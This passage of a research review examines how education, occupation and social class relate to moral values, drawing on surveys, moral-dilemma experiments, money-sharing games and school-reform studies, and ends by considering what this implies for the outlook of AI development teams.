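Many participants had also volunteered on YourMorals, a website run by the researchers who developed the theory. People without degrees who volunteer to fill in moral questionnaires are probably not typical of people without degrees. The statistical model for authority implies a correlation with education of about −0.06 among YourMorals volunteers and about −0.14 in other samples that used the standard questionnaire. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only 2% of the variation.

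That is still well below the 9.4% for authoritarianism in Germany. The German sample was representative, and its analysis corrected for random error in people's answers, which makes differences between groups look clearer. The questions also differ. A person can think that respect for authority is relevant to right and wrong without wanting a strong leader to crack down on troublemakers, and education may be more closely related to support for a crackdown than to respect for authority.

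### Engineers, teachers and managers

People with the same education and similar pay can do very different work. *Occupations as a Site of Political Preference Formation*, by the political scientists Herbert Kitschelt and Philipp Rehm, proposes that people carry the reasoning they use at work into the rest of their lives. An engineer looks for the solution that meets the requirements, a manager weighs costs and gives instructions, and a teacher or nurse has to deal with each person's circumstances. Kitschelt and Rehm found that work experience correlated with political attitudes in the European Social Survey in ways that fit this idea, though a correlation can't show whether people's jobs shaped their views or their views led them to their jobs. Their proposal resembles the sociologist Melvin Kohn's older argument that people who direct their own work come to value self-direction.

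The broadest comparison of occupations by basic values is *Values and work environment* (2004), in which Ariel Knafo and Lilach Sagiv surveyed 652 Israeli workers in 32 occupations. They used Schwartz's values and grouped the occupations by kind of work. Workers in "social" occupations, which involve helping or teaching, gave more importance to other people's welfare and less to power and achievement. Those in "enterprising" occupations, which involve persuading and leading, gave less importance to universalism, the concern for all people and for nature. Workers in "investigative" occupations such as research gave high importance to self-direction and little to tradition, while those in artistic occupations gave little importance to conformity.

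Knafo and Sagiv averaged the answers of about 20 people in each occupation before looking for these patterns. Averaging removes disagreements among people who do the same job, so the results describe a typical social worker or manager and could describe any particular one poorly.

Larger samples of single occupations give similar results. *Value Preferences of Social Workers* compared 641 Israeli social workers with 1,600 Israeli Jews from the general population. The social workers cared more about others' welfare and less about status, security and tradition. Women made up 91% of the social workers but only 52% of the comparison group, so gender may explain part of the difference despite the statistical adjustments. By contrast, Gandal, Roccas and colleagues found in *Personal value priorities of economists* that economics students gave more importance to power and achievement, and less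 to universalism, than other students did. These differences were already present at the start of their first year, before they had studied much economics.

For politics, the best evidence is van de Werfhorst's analysis of 234,306 people aged 25 to 65, which compares occupations among people with the same level of education and adjusts for age, sex and country. Professors placed themselves about 0.2 standard deviations to the left of other professionals politically, and were more favourable to immigration by a similar amount. Professors and managers differed by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on the question. That gap is wider than the difference of roughly 0.18 that education makes to the authority foundation, although the questions are different.

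Engineers and accountants were the most conservative of the professional groups, and engineers agreed with one another more than members of most other groups did. Artists were about as left-wing as professors. Teachers leaned left on economic matters, including redistribution, but did not stand out on immigration. Among people with social science degrees, professors hardly differed from other professionals, which suggests that what people study matters as well as where they work.

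Hooghe, Marks and Kamphorst (2024), in *Field of Education and Political Behavior*, studied how people's field of education relates to their vote in 15 European countries. They rated fields by how much of the training is cultural and communicative, as in history or teaching, compared with economic and technical, as in accounting or engineering. People from cultural and communicative fields were more likely to vote for green parties, and those from economic and technical fields for nationalist ones. The pattern held among people with and without higher education, and after the researchers controlled for gender. Much of it existed before people began their studies. Kamphorst, Hooghe and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to the workplace and use it to help explain why women and men vote differently.

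These divisions make "the values of the professional class" a rather loose phrase. A specification written by a company's engineers might differ from one written by former academics, even if every author had a degree. But in van de Werfhorst's results, graduates in almost every occupational group, including managers, were more liberal than the average European on immigration and placed themselves further to the left. This pattern did not hold for redistribution. If professionals do share an outlook, it is probably closer to cultural liberalism with modest enthusiasm for economic equality than to left-wing politics across the board.

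### Country and class

Most of these studies can't show whether country or class matters more, because they subtract each country's average before comparing classes. Van de Werfhorst does this too. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two occupations is therefore a gap between people in the same country, and the gap between two countries could be much larger.

Country seems to matter more for beliefs about whether people deserve their success. Trautmann and colleagues cite figures showing that about 30% of Americans think social status depends mostly on luck, compared with about 55% of the Dutch. If the underlying belief is normally distributed in both countries, the difference is roughly 0.65 standard deviations. Dutch graduates and other Dutch people differ by about 0.36 standard deviations in their support for redistribution. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but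 the average Dutch and American citizen may well disagree about economic fairness more than Dutch people with and without degrees do.

Whether class makes a difference can also depend on the country. *Preferences for Income Redistribution in Unequal Contexts* covers 17 Latin American countries between 2008 and 2018. Richer and poorer people differed significantly in their support for redistribution in only two of them, so the European pattern, in which people with higher incomes support it less, does not hold everywhere. In Castilla-Estévez's pooled data, people with higher incomes put more weight on authority in American samples, but not elsewhere.

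*The education gap over immigration and socioeconomic security* reports that graduates and other people differ more over immigration in countries that spend more on welfare. Graduates held much the same views whatever their country spent, but people with less education were more hostile to immigration where spending was high. National wealth, unemployment and inequality made no such difference. A model that reflected the views of Danish and Bulgarian graduates might therefore give the same answers about immigration in both countries, but be close to public opinion in one and far from it in the other.

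### Agreement, wording and refusals

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, and survey researchers have long suspected that people with less schooling do so more often. This is a serious problem for research on authoritarianism, because on many older scales agreeing is always the authoritarian answer. *Changes in authoritarianism before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, another German study that finds less authoritarianism among the more educated, notes the long debate over the problem. Newer scales include statements that an authoritarian would disagree with, and this has worked reasonably well.

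The same habit of agreeing could make working-class support for redistribution look higher than it is. The European Social Survey asks whether people agree that "the government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels", so people who habitually agree count as egalitarians. On immigration, the survey instead asks people to choose a point between two opposites, such as whether immigrants make the country a worse or a better place to live. The education gap over immigration is therefore unlikely to be a product of this habit.

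A tendency among less educated people to give higher ratings can't fully explain the results for moral foundations either. If it did, they would score higher on all five foundations. They score higher on loyalty, authority and purity, but very slightly lower on care and fairness. The tendency might even hide a larger difference in care and fairness by raising their scores.

The wording of a survey question can change which groups appear tolerant. Most questions about immigration don't describe the immigrants, and many respondents probably picture people who would compete for low-paid work. Manstead reviews research in which highly educated people also expressed prejudice against immigrants when researchers described the immigrants as highly educated. Graduates may appear tolerant in surveys partly because they don't have to compete with the immigrants they picture.

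Surveys also miss everyone who refuses to take part. In the Dutch survey from 1985, 56% of those approached agreed to an interview, and response rates in most European Social Survey countries are between 50% and 70%. Researchers can give extra weight to less educated respondents, but that helps only if they resemble the less educated people who refused. Trautmann and colleagues found that people without degrees were less trusting of strangers, which would include interviewers. If the most distrustful people refuse, surveys probably understate class differences, at least on questions where trust matters.

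## Experiments with moral dilemmas and shared money

Experimenters make people choose between two things they probably care about, such as one life and five lives, or an equal split and a larger total. These choices can reveal priorities that are missed by value surveys, which mostly ask how much people care about fairness or authority in general. But many of the experiments are small, and some of the best-known class differences have shrunk or disappeared in later studies.

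### Pushing the stranger

In *For Whom Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, Côté, Piff and Willer (2013) predicted that upper-class people would be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, because they would feel less for the person sacrificed. They reasoned that people with little money depend more on one another and so become more responsive to other people's suffering.

The researchers first gave two dilemmas to 277 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One was the footbridge dilemma. In the other, the standard trolley case, the respondent is driving the trolley and can hit a switch that diverts it from five workers to one. In both dilemmas, one person dies to save five, but 69% of respondents approved of hitting the switch and only 32% approved of pushing the stranger. The researchers measured class by how well off people felt,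 both now and as children, averaging their agreement with six statements such as "I grew up in a relatively wealthy neighborhood".

People who felt richer were more likely to approve of the push. Each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of approval by about 1.5, which implies approval of roughly 43% among people one standard deviation above the average and 22% among those one below. The pattern held after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity, religiosity and politics. For the switch, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two dilemmas only just reached significance, so the evidence that class matters more for the push than for the switch is weaker than the evidence that it matters for the push.

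The stakes in the second study were raffle tickets rather than lives. Each of 229 participants believed they were in a group of five and could take up to five "experiment dollars" from one member. Each dollar taken gave two dollars to each of three other members, or six in total. The participant gained nothing either way. Participants with higher household incomes tended to take more, but the correlation was 0.16, so income accounted for less than 3% of the variation. They also tended to report less sympathy for the person losing money. When the researchers controlled for this, the link between income and taking money shrank by more than a third, so lower sympathy seemed to explain part of it.

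In the third study, the researchers asked half of the 91 participants to write at least three sentences about how the losing member would feel. Higher income predicted taking more money only among participants who had not done the writing. This is the most direct evidence for the role of empathy. However, each group had only about 45 people, and the difference between the groups was significant only when the analysis included the control variables.

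Côté and colleagues showed pictures to another 227 people to test whether poorer people feel all emotions more strongly. Pictures of people in need aroused more empathy in participants with lower incomes. Pictures chosen to arouse pride or amusement affected richer and poorer participants about equally.

### Concern for results and concern for rules

A person who refuses to push the stranger may think killing is forbidden or may not care much whether five other strangers die, while a person who pushes may care a great deal about the five or have few qualms about killing. A single yes-or-no answer shows only which consideration was stronger. Côté and colleagues themselves cite evidence that Machiavellian people make more utilitarian judgments, probably not because they care more about other people.

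Tutić, Haiser and Krumpal (2024), in *Social class and moral judgment*, argue that the original finding is better evidence about people's commitment to moral rules than about their concern for outcomes. Both dilemmas trade one life for five, so people who care more about outcomes should be more willing to act in both. Only the footbridge dilemma involves using someone's body to stop the trolley. If class matters on the footbridge but not at the switch, the natural explanation is that upper-class people object less to the act, rather than that they care more about the number of lives saved.

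To measure the two concerns separately, they used process dissociation, a technique that presents each dilemma in two versions. In one, the harm does not maximize welfare, so concern for results and a rule against harm both count against it. In the other, the harm does maximize welfare, so the two concerns conflict. In one dilemma, a young woman asks a surgeon for an abortion. In the first version, she has not finished school and would face life on welfare benefits as a single mother. In the second, she will die unless the pregnancy ends, and the baby is too young to survive.

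The model assumes that a person judges by results with probability U. Otherwise, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability D. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm when it does not maximize welfare) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm when it maximizes welfare) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject harm when it does not maximize welfare) − P(reject harm when it does)

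D = P(reject harm when it maximizes welfare) / (1 − U)

A person who rejects 90% of the harms that do not maximize welfare and 50% of those that do has a U of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and a D of 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. A person who rejects 70% and 50% has a U of 0.20 and a D of 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63. A researcher who used only dilemmas like the footbridge would call these two people equally utilitarian, since each rejects half of the harms that maximize welfare. Judged by U and D, the first person cares more about results and also objects more strongly to harm.

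Tutić and colleagues gave five such pairs to 2,515 German adults from an online panel. They measured SES by combining household income, education and occupational prestige. People with higher SES had a slightly higher U (correlation 0.04) and a somewhat lower D (correlation −0.10). Even the larger correlation accounts for only 1% of the variation. U and D correlated with each other at only −0.17, so they are not opposite ends of one scale.

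Empathy explained very little. High-SES people did better on the kind of puzzles Royzman and colleagues used to measure reflection, and this accounted for nearly all of their small lead in U. Neither the puzzles nor empathy explained the gap in D. This fits poorly with the theory of Côté and colleagues, in which a lack of empathy should weaken the objection to harm in particular. But the German survey measured people's sympathy in general, which may differ from the feelings towards one particular victim that Côté and colleagues asked about.

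The German figures are also less precise than the sample size suggests. With five dilemmas of each kind, a person's rejection rate can take only six values, which makes the scores coarse and probably weakens the correlations. Nearly half of the respondents had not given a usable occupation, so the researchers estimated their occupational prestige from their other answers.

In the abortion pair, high-SES respondents were more likely to approve of the abortion in both versions, but the class difference was larger when the mother's life was not in danger. A greater concern for results would produce the opposite pattern, so people were probably applying their views on abortion instead of adding up welfare. Averaged over all five pairs, U rises by about 0.011 for each standard deviation of SES. Without the abortion pair, it would rise by about 0.024, which is close to the gap in D. The finding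 that classes differ more over rules than over results may therefore depend on one contentious example.

D also covers only the rule against actively causing harm, not duties such as keeping a promise to a dying mother or respecting a flag, which low-SES adults defended in the 1993 interviews.

### Lack of money and harsher judgments

In *A lack of material resources causes harsher moral judgments*, Pitesa and Thau (2014) offer a different reason why poorer people might object more to harm. A theft or an assault harms them more because they can't easily replace what they lose or take time off work to recover. They therefore have more reason to condemn these acts, and condemnation may help deter such acts.

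The researchers analysed 85,475 responses from 56 countries in the World Values Survey, which asks people to rate how justifiable various acts are on a scale from 1 to 10. PsyPost lists the eight acts as lying, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes, joyriding, drunk driving, buying stolen goods and fighting with the police. People with lower household incomes were slightly stricter, with a gap of about 0.1 points between the lowest and highest of ten income groups. Education made no difference after the researchers allowed for income, occupation and other characteristics.

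The survey is a weak test of the theory. Pitesa and Thau define harmful acts as those directed at another person, but fare dodging has no individual victim. Richer people might also excuse tax cheating because they have more to gain from it, as the wealthy members of Trautmann's Dutch panel may have done. Higher inflation went with harsher judgments among people with low incomes but not those with high incomes, which is a better sign that money itself matters.

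The next experiment made some participants feel poorer than others. The researchers asked 203 Americans to report their monthly income on one of two scales. One ran from "$0–$1,000" to "over $500,000", which put most people near the bottom, and the other ran from "$0–$50" to "over $500", which put most people near the top. The participants then judged five acts, either harmful ones, such as throwing a steak in a stranger's face, or harmless offences, such as eating a steak with one's hands in a fancy restaurant.

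Participants who had used the scale that made them feel poor judged the harmful acts more harshly, at 6.36 out of 7 compared with 5.91. They also felt more vulnerable, which seemed to account for their harsher judgments. But the difference in judgment is suspiciously large, at about one standard deviation, given that the scales changed how low people considered their own income by only about 0.4 standard deviations. With about 50 people in each group, the true effect could easily be much smaller.

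Judgments of the harmless offences hardly differed, at 4.51 for those who felt poor and 4.64 for the others. In one of these offences, a man masturbates with a piece of meat before cooking and eating it, and in another, a son cooks his mother's body because she asked her family to eat it. Feeling poor for a few minutes therefore did not produce the class gap that Haidt and colleagues found with the chicken story. A lifetime of being poor might produce that gap, but money worries are not an obvious explanation for it.

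### Equal shares or a bigger total

Sharing money can involve the conflict between results and fairness without involving deaths. In "The Distributional Preferences of an Elite" (2015), Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits compared 208 students at Yale Law School, many of whom could expect to hold powerful jobs, with 309 Americans aged 40 or under who were broadly representative of the population. According to *Economic Inequality* (2015), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice, each player divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger, and the researchers varied how much the player had to give up for the stranger to gain a dollar.

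Suppose a player has $10. If giving the stranger a dollar costs $4, a player who wants equal payoffs will spend $8, and both will end up with $2. If it costs 25 cents, the same player will spend only $2, and both will have $8. A player who wants the largest total will keep everything in the first case and give everything away in the second, turning $10 into $40. The researchers could therefore tell the two apart, because as giving became more expensive, the first kind of player would spend more on the stranger and the second would spend less. They measured selfishness separately, by how much weight a player gave to the stranger's payoff.

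Almost 80% of the law students favoured efficiency, meaning the larger total, compared with just under half of the broader sample. Party does not explain the difference, because Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the students by more than ten to one. Slate (2015) reports that two other groups fell between the law students and the broader sample. One was undergraduates at Berkeley, and the other was Americans with postgraduate degrees and household incomes above $100,000. The Berkeley students favoured efficiency by about three to two, according to Boston University.

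The law students were also more selfish than the broader sample, but the two intermediate groups were more selfish still, which is hard to explain by status alone. In *Are elites really less fair-minded?*, Nax and colleagues (2021) suggest a simpler explanation, that the groups played different versions of the game. The broader sample played the standard version, in which one person gives and the other only receives. The elite groups played versions in which people could both give and receive, so a player might feel less need to give to somebody who was also deciding how much to keep. When Nax and colleagues used the standard rules for everyone, they found no significant class difference in fair-mindedness, and if anything the elites were fairer.

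The mismatch also casts some doubt on the efficiency result, but a newer experiment supports it. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) had 271 MBA students at Cornell University, 91% of whom wanted to be managers, divide money between pairs of online workers. The students were dividing other people's money, so selfishness could not affect their choices. In each pair, one worker had won $6 and the other nothing. In one version the winner had done better at a task, and in another the winner had been lucky in a coin toss. In a third, the winner was again lucky, but half of any money taken from the winner was lost before it reached the loser.

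The table shows the inequality that remained after the students' first decision, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if both workers get the same amount and 1 if one gets everything. The American figures for luck and performance combine four representative samples, and the figure for waste comes from one of them.

| Situation | MBA students | Americans in general |
|---|---|---|
| Winner was lucky | 0.43 | 0.29 |
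| Winner performed better | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Increase when moving money wastes half of it | +0.21 | +0.01 |

A Gini of 0.43 corresponds to splitting the $6 into about $4.30 and $1.70, while 0.29 corresponds to about $3.90 and $2.10. The gap of 0.14 between the students and other Americans is about two thirds of the large gap between the United States and Norway in an earlier experiment of this kind.

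The MBA students' reaction to waste is the clearest result. Other Americans barely changed their choices when redistribution became wasteful, and the difference between them and the MBA students was statistically significant. Undergraduate business students at Cornell responded much as the MBA students did. The result for luck is less consistent, because the MBA students differed significantly from only two of the four American samples.

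Many of the students did not follow any standard idea of fairness. Preuss and colleagues analyzed all the students' decisions and found that about a fifth distinguished between luck and merit, moving more money to unlucky workers than to workers who had performed worse, but still left the lucky winner with more.

### Rich people, doctors and future managers

The law school results may not hold for rich or highly educated people in general. Markovits told Yale Daily News, in *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*, that they were "an eliteness effect", and the evidence on income is mixed. Preuss and colleagues reanalysed one of the representative samples and found that Americans with household incomes above $100,000 did accept more inequality when redistribution was wasteful, with the Gini rising by 0.17. But in another sample, when luck decided the winners, the richest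 5% by income or wealth left a Gini of only 0.27, about the same as Americans in general. The future managers accepted much more inequality due to luck than people who were already rich.

Doctors fit the idea of an elite outlook even less well. Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, found that doctors were twice as likely to be altruistic as people in their other samples, and no different from the general population on equality and efficiency. The doctors also differed from rich, highly educated Americans, so Li and colleagues think education and income are unlikely to explain their altruism. Medical students, by contrast, were less altruistic and more focused on efficiency than the average American. Doctors may change as they practise, or older generations may always have been different, so medical students' preferences may not match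 those of practising doctors.

Education and income also leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained. In a large and varied sample of Americans, *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2016) found that standard socioeconomic and demographic measures explained little of the variation in fair-mindedness or in the choice between equality and efficiency. What people learn may matter too. *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2009) found that Yale law students randomly assigned to economics-minded teachers put more weight on efficiency.

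### Does higher class make people behave worse?

The psychologist Paul Piff and his collaborators made the best-known claim in this field, that upper-class people are less generous and less ethical. Côté and colleagues summarize the early experiments. In 2010, Piff's team reported that upper-class participants were less likely to help a stranger in need, apparently because they felt less compassion. In 2012, it reported that upper-class people were more inclined to harm others for personal gain. In two of the 2012 studies, observers watching traffic found that drivers of expensive-looking cars more often cut off other drivers at an intersection and pedestrians at a crosswalk. A car is a poor measure of class, because it also reflects how much people care about cars.

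Côté and colleagues thought their results partly corrected this picture. The upper-class participants in the raffle game took money from one person to benefit three others, and gained nothing themselves. The same lack of sympathy that makes somebody slow to help might make them useful to a group facing a painful decision.

"A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior" (2015), by Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle, reports eight studies with much larger, representative samples from several countries, and none found the effect that Piff's work predicted. People of higher class were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income, and volunteered more. They were also more trusting and trustworthy in a money game with a stranger. Most of this evidence relies on people's own reports, and people may exaggerate how much they give. The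 money game doesn't rely on self-reports, but Trautmann's similar test found no significant difference by any measure of status.

Stéphane Côté, Julian House and Robb Willer (2015) proposed that both sides could be right. Higher-income people might be less generous only where inequality is high, which would explain why results vary from place to place. The only replication attempt listed in FORRT's replication database, under the entry *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous*, failed. It was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), a project by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues. The idea could still be right, but this failure leaves little reason to rely on it.

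The best summary of the research on cheating is a meta-analysis by Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2021), *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior*, which pooled the results of 44 published and unpublished studies with 6,921 participants. Low social class made almost no difference to unethical behaviour for money, with an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Temporary shortages had larger effects. People cheated more when they were short of money (0.24), when they were reminded of scarcity (0.32), and when they were hungry or thirsty (0.39).

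The average effect of class could hide opposite effects in different situations. Elbæk and colleagues describe work by Dubois et al. (2015) in which lower-class people were more likely to behave unethically only when it benefited their own group. They also cite Sharma et al. (2014), who found that people made to feel financially deprived cheated more and judged cheating less immoral. That seems to contradict Pitesa and Thau, whose participants became stricter when they felt poor. Perhaps people who feel short of money condemn harms they might suffer and excuse cheating they might profit from. If so, it would be wrong to call poorer people "stricter" or "more lenient" without naming the offence.

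The preference for efficiency among elite law and business students is the best-supported class-related difference in these experiments. Two teams found it with different designs, and the business students had no money of their own at stake. The evidence that the whole professional class shares this preference is much weaker, given the results for doctors. It is plausible that higher-class people object slightly less to active harm. The footbridge study, the German dilemmas and the World Values Survey all point in that direction, but they measure class differently, and the two larger samples show only tiny gaps. The evidence does not support the broader claim that higher-class people are less generous or less honest.

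## Evidence on whether schooling and work change moral values

Researchers have found that practising doctors were more altruistic than medical students, and that at the start of their first year, economics students already valued power more than other students did. The first result may reflect work changing people, and the second may reflect people choosing work that suits them. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by questioning people only once. They have to follow the same people for years, or compare similar people who ended up in different schooling or work because of a rule or an accident of birth.

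### Obedience at work and at home

Melvin Kohn made the classic case that work changes people. He argued that parents who do repetitive tasks under close supervision get by through obedience and come to value it in their children, while parents whose jobs rely on their own judgment come to value independence. This would help explain why the 10- to 12-year-olds interviewed in 1993 already differed by class, although they had neither jobs nor degrees.

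Kohn and his colleague Carmi Schooler tested the part of this theory that concerns adults. Interviewers questioned 3,101 employed American men in 1964 and 687 of them again in 1974. The researchers rated how complex, how routine and how closely supervised each man's job was. *Job Conditions and Personality* (Kohn and Schooler, 1982) defines complex work as work that requires "thought and independent judgment", which is much of what distinguishes a professional job.

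The measure of a "self-directed" outlook includes some moral views. One set of statements was about authority, such as that obedience to parents is the most important thing to teach children and that no decent man can respect a woman who has had premarital sex. Another was about personal morality, such as that people may do as they like provided they don't get into trouble. A third was about fatalism, the belief that outside forces control one's life. Self-directed people tend to reject all three kinds of statement.

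Kohn and Schooler found that self-directed work led to a more self-directed outlook, and that men with that outlook moved over time into jobs that gave them more freedom. *Work made us what we are* (Fujihara, Kikkawa and Schooler, 2018) reports the same two-way pattern among older American and Japanese men.

The American project returned to its participants again in 1994–95. *Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers* (Schooler, Mulatu and Oates, 2004) analysed the 244 people who were still working, 166 men and 78 women who had been married to men in the study. Work and outlook still affected each other, even among people over 57. The researchers measured intellectual flexibility with puzzles and practical questions, such as where to put a hamburger stand. A one-standard-deviation increase in the self-direction of someone's work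 raised their flexibility by about 0.52 standard deviations. The effect of flexibility on work was only 0.09 and not significant, although it reached significance in a second analysis that separated younger and older workers.

To separate the two directions of influence in these estimates, Schooler and colleagues made a strong assumption that a person's 1974 job had no direct effect on their outlook 20 years later, and that their 1974 outlook had no direct effect on their later job. They accept that their figures therefore mix recent influences with old ones. There was also not much change to explain. *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility* (Kohn and Schooler, 1978) had earlier found that the complexity of men's work and their intellectual flexibility were both highly stable over ten years.

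Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says, which may also inflate the link between work and outlook. In the 1994–95 analysis, agreeing with any of the nine statements about authority and morality counted against self-direction. The researchers treated frequent agreement as a sign of low intellectual flexibility, so they had reason to expect more of it from people in simple jobs.

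### Just before and just after a cutoff

Governments have created something close to an experiment on schooling by raising the school-leaving age. Pupils born just before the cutoff date could still leave at the old age, while those born just after it had to stay longer. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if attitudes jump at the cutoff, the extra schooling is the likely cause.

Most pupils would have stayed in school without the reform, so researchers divide the average change in attitudes by the average change in schooling. If a reform adds 0.3 years of schooling on average and reduces opposition to immigration by 3 percentage points, the estimated effect of a full year is a 10-point reduction. This estimate applies only to the pupils whom the law kept in school.

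Cavaille and Marshall (2018), in *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, studied six such reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. Pupils who had to stay in school for at least another year were less likely to oppose immigration or feel close to far-right parties later in life. *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration?* (2018) found a similar effect from a West German reform, with an extra year of school making people about six percentage points less likely to be very concerned about immigration.

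Not every reform had this effect. Ralph Scott's *Does university make you more liberal?* (2022) cites a Norwegian study that found no significant change. What schools teach may matter too. Österman and Robinson (2022) point out in *Educating Democrats or Autocrats?* that democratic and authoritarian governments both use schools to instil the values that support them.

School-leaving reforms mainly affect teenagers who wanted to leave early, few of whom were heading for professional jobs. The students in a Romanian study were closer to the professional class. *Higher Education and Cultural Liberalism* (Apfeld, Coman and colleagues, 2023) compared students who narrowly passed the national exam required for university with those who narrowly failed. University made people more liberal on an index of cultural questions about matters such as sexuality, abortion, divorce and religion. But John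 Gerring, one of the researchers, told The Daily Texan, in *Your wacky uncle may be right* (2022), that it also made them less inclined to support redistribution and more likely to attend religious services.

*Education and Partisanship* (Firoozi, 2025), the largest study of this kind, concerns party registration in the United States. A child who turns five on the cutoff date for starting school, 1 September in Florida or 2 December in California, starts a year before a child born a day later. Both are allowed to drop out at the same age, by which time the first child has completed an extra year. Few people drop out that early, so the average difference is only 0.15 to 0.20 years of schooling. Firoozi compared more than 5 million voters born within ten weeks of the cutoffs and estimated that a full extra year of late high school reduces Republican registration by 2 to 3 percentage points,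 an effect that lasts until at least age 50.

Children born just before the cutoff are also the youngest in their class, which could affect them in other ways. A second comparison in the same paper avoids this problem. The University of California gave preference to applicants in the top 4% of their high school class, and those just above that line were less likely to register as Republicans than those just below it. The effect was again 2 to 3 points for each year completed at a highly selective campus. Fellow students seem to have been the main influence. Professors' ideology was either unrelated to their students' later views or associated with opposite views.

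Party registration is a poor guide to moral views because schooling can move people left on some questions and right on others. Scott cites a British reform in which each extra year of school made people more likely to vote Conservative, apparently because it raised their incomes. The Romanian results also suggest that schooling moves people right on economics, which matches the surveys in which graduates were culturally liberal but less supportive of redistribution.

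### Before and after a degree

Scott followed people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. He compared how much each graduate's views changed after getting a degree with how much other people's views changed over the same years. Anything fixed about a person, such as their parents or their childhood, cancels out of this comparison.

In Scott's study, a degree reduced authoritarianism by about 0.3 standard deviations and racial prejudice by about 0.15. It also moved people to the right on economics, by 0.15 to 0.35 depending on how he handled missing answers. That choice matters because only 1,520 of the roughly 17,000 people in the original survey answered every question he needed. Most of the change had appeared by age 26, and views were fairly stable afterwards. The method can't rule out that future graduates were already becoming more liberal for other reasons between 16 and 26.

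The German survey, in which education accounted for 9.4% of the variation in authoritarianism, gives a rough idea of how much of the raw gap this explains. If half the population had a degree, graduates and others would be about 0.65 standard deviations apart. Scott's 0.3 would be nearly half of that gap, with the rest due to who goes to university in the first place. This estimate could be well off, because the two studies used different questions in different countries.

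Elizabeth Simon reached a much lower figure by comparing British siblings, who share their parents and most of their upbringing. The table, from Simon's *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (2022), shows how much graduates' views differed from non-graduates' on five-point scales. Positive numbers mean graduates were more liberal or left-wing, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

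| Attitude | Raw gap | After adjusting for background, earlier views and occupation | Between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.05 (−0.08 to +0.18) |
| Environment | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.12 (−0.35 to +0.11) |
| Left-wing economics | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 (−0.16 to +0.14) |

When siblings were compared, only 12% of the raw gap on gender equality remained. Simon concludes that graduates differ mainly because of the homes they come from and the positions they reach later, and that university has at most a small direct effect. The confidence intervals allow other readings, since the one for gender equality includes both zero and the full 0.18 gap that remained after the ordinary adjustments. Simon argues that the cultural effects would have been significant in a larger sample, but this assumes that the estimates would have stayed the same.

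The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Simon adjusted for occupation. If a degree leads to a professional job and the job changes someone's views, her figures exclude that change and Scott's include it. Views on gender and the environment may also respond less to university than authoritarianism does. However, Scott describes an American study by Campbell and Horowitz (2016) that compared siblings and found graduates significantly more supportive of gender equality and civil liberties.

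Newer research also finds small changes. Simon, Devine and Furlong used a British panel and found that students became slightly more left-wing and liberal. Their result agrees with Scott's on culture but not on economics. PsyPost reports that American students also move left, but by less than the public assumes.

The best evidence on moral views themselves is *College and the "Culture War"* (Broćić and Miles, 2021), which followed American teenagers until they were 23 to 29. College had no clear effect on concern for others (the care and fairness foundations), but it reduced concern for social order (loyalty, authority and purity). People with a bachelor's degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences scored 0.34 standard deviations lower on social order than people who never went to college. Graduates in science and engineering also scored lower, but those in business did not differ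 clearly. Participants answered the moral foundations questionnaire only once, at the end, so these figures depend on how well the analysis adjusted for earlier differences such as religion, school grades and parents' politics.

Humanities and science students became slightly less likely during college to agree that there are "no definite rights and wrongs for everybody", so college did not make these students relativists. This may be consistent with the 1993 students' reluctance to condemn foreign customs, because a student who accepts both a country that eats dogs and one that doesn't may firmly believe that everyone, everywhere, should be left alone to choose.

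### From a working-class home to a professional job

None of these studies follows people from working-class homes into professional work and compares them with colleagues who grew up in professional homes. The evidence on whether people who make this move keep their earlier moral views is therefore indirect.

Some of the evidence suggests that schooling and work do change moral values. Scott's graduates became less authoritarian than they had been at 16, and Kohn and Schooler's participants were still responding to their jobs late in their careers. If fellow students change one another's politics, colleagues may well do the same. Broćić and Miles found that a humanities or social science degree had no significant effect on moral relativism among students from liberal homes, as one would expect if college mostly changes people raised with different views. But this comparison grouped students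 by their parents' politics rather than their parents' class, and the groups were small.

Simon's study of siblings suggests that people keep more of what they learned at home. But poor families whose children reach university may not be typical of poor families, and some of those children may have held unusual views before university.

This evidence suggests that recruiting people from poorer homes would probably change the moral outlook of an AI developer's team less than one would expect from the recruits' origins. Suppose that people from working-class homes who have no degree are, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more authoritarian than a team of graduates from professional homes. If a degree accounts for 0.3 of that gap, as Scott's estimate would imply, graduates from working-class homes would differ from the team by only 0.3. Replacing half the team with them would move its average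 by 0.15, compared with 0.3 if they still thought like the people they grew up with. If Simon is right that a degree does little, the change would be closer to 0.3, unless the recruits already differed from those people before university.

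## The education and occupations of AI developers and annotators

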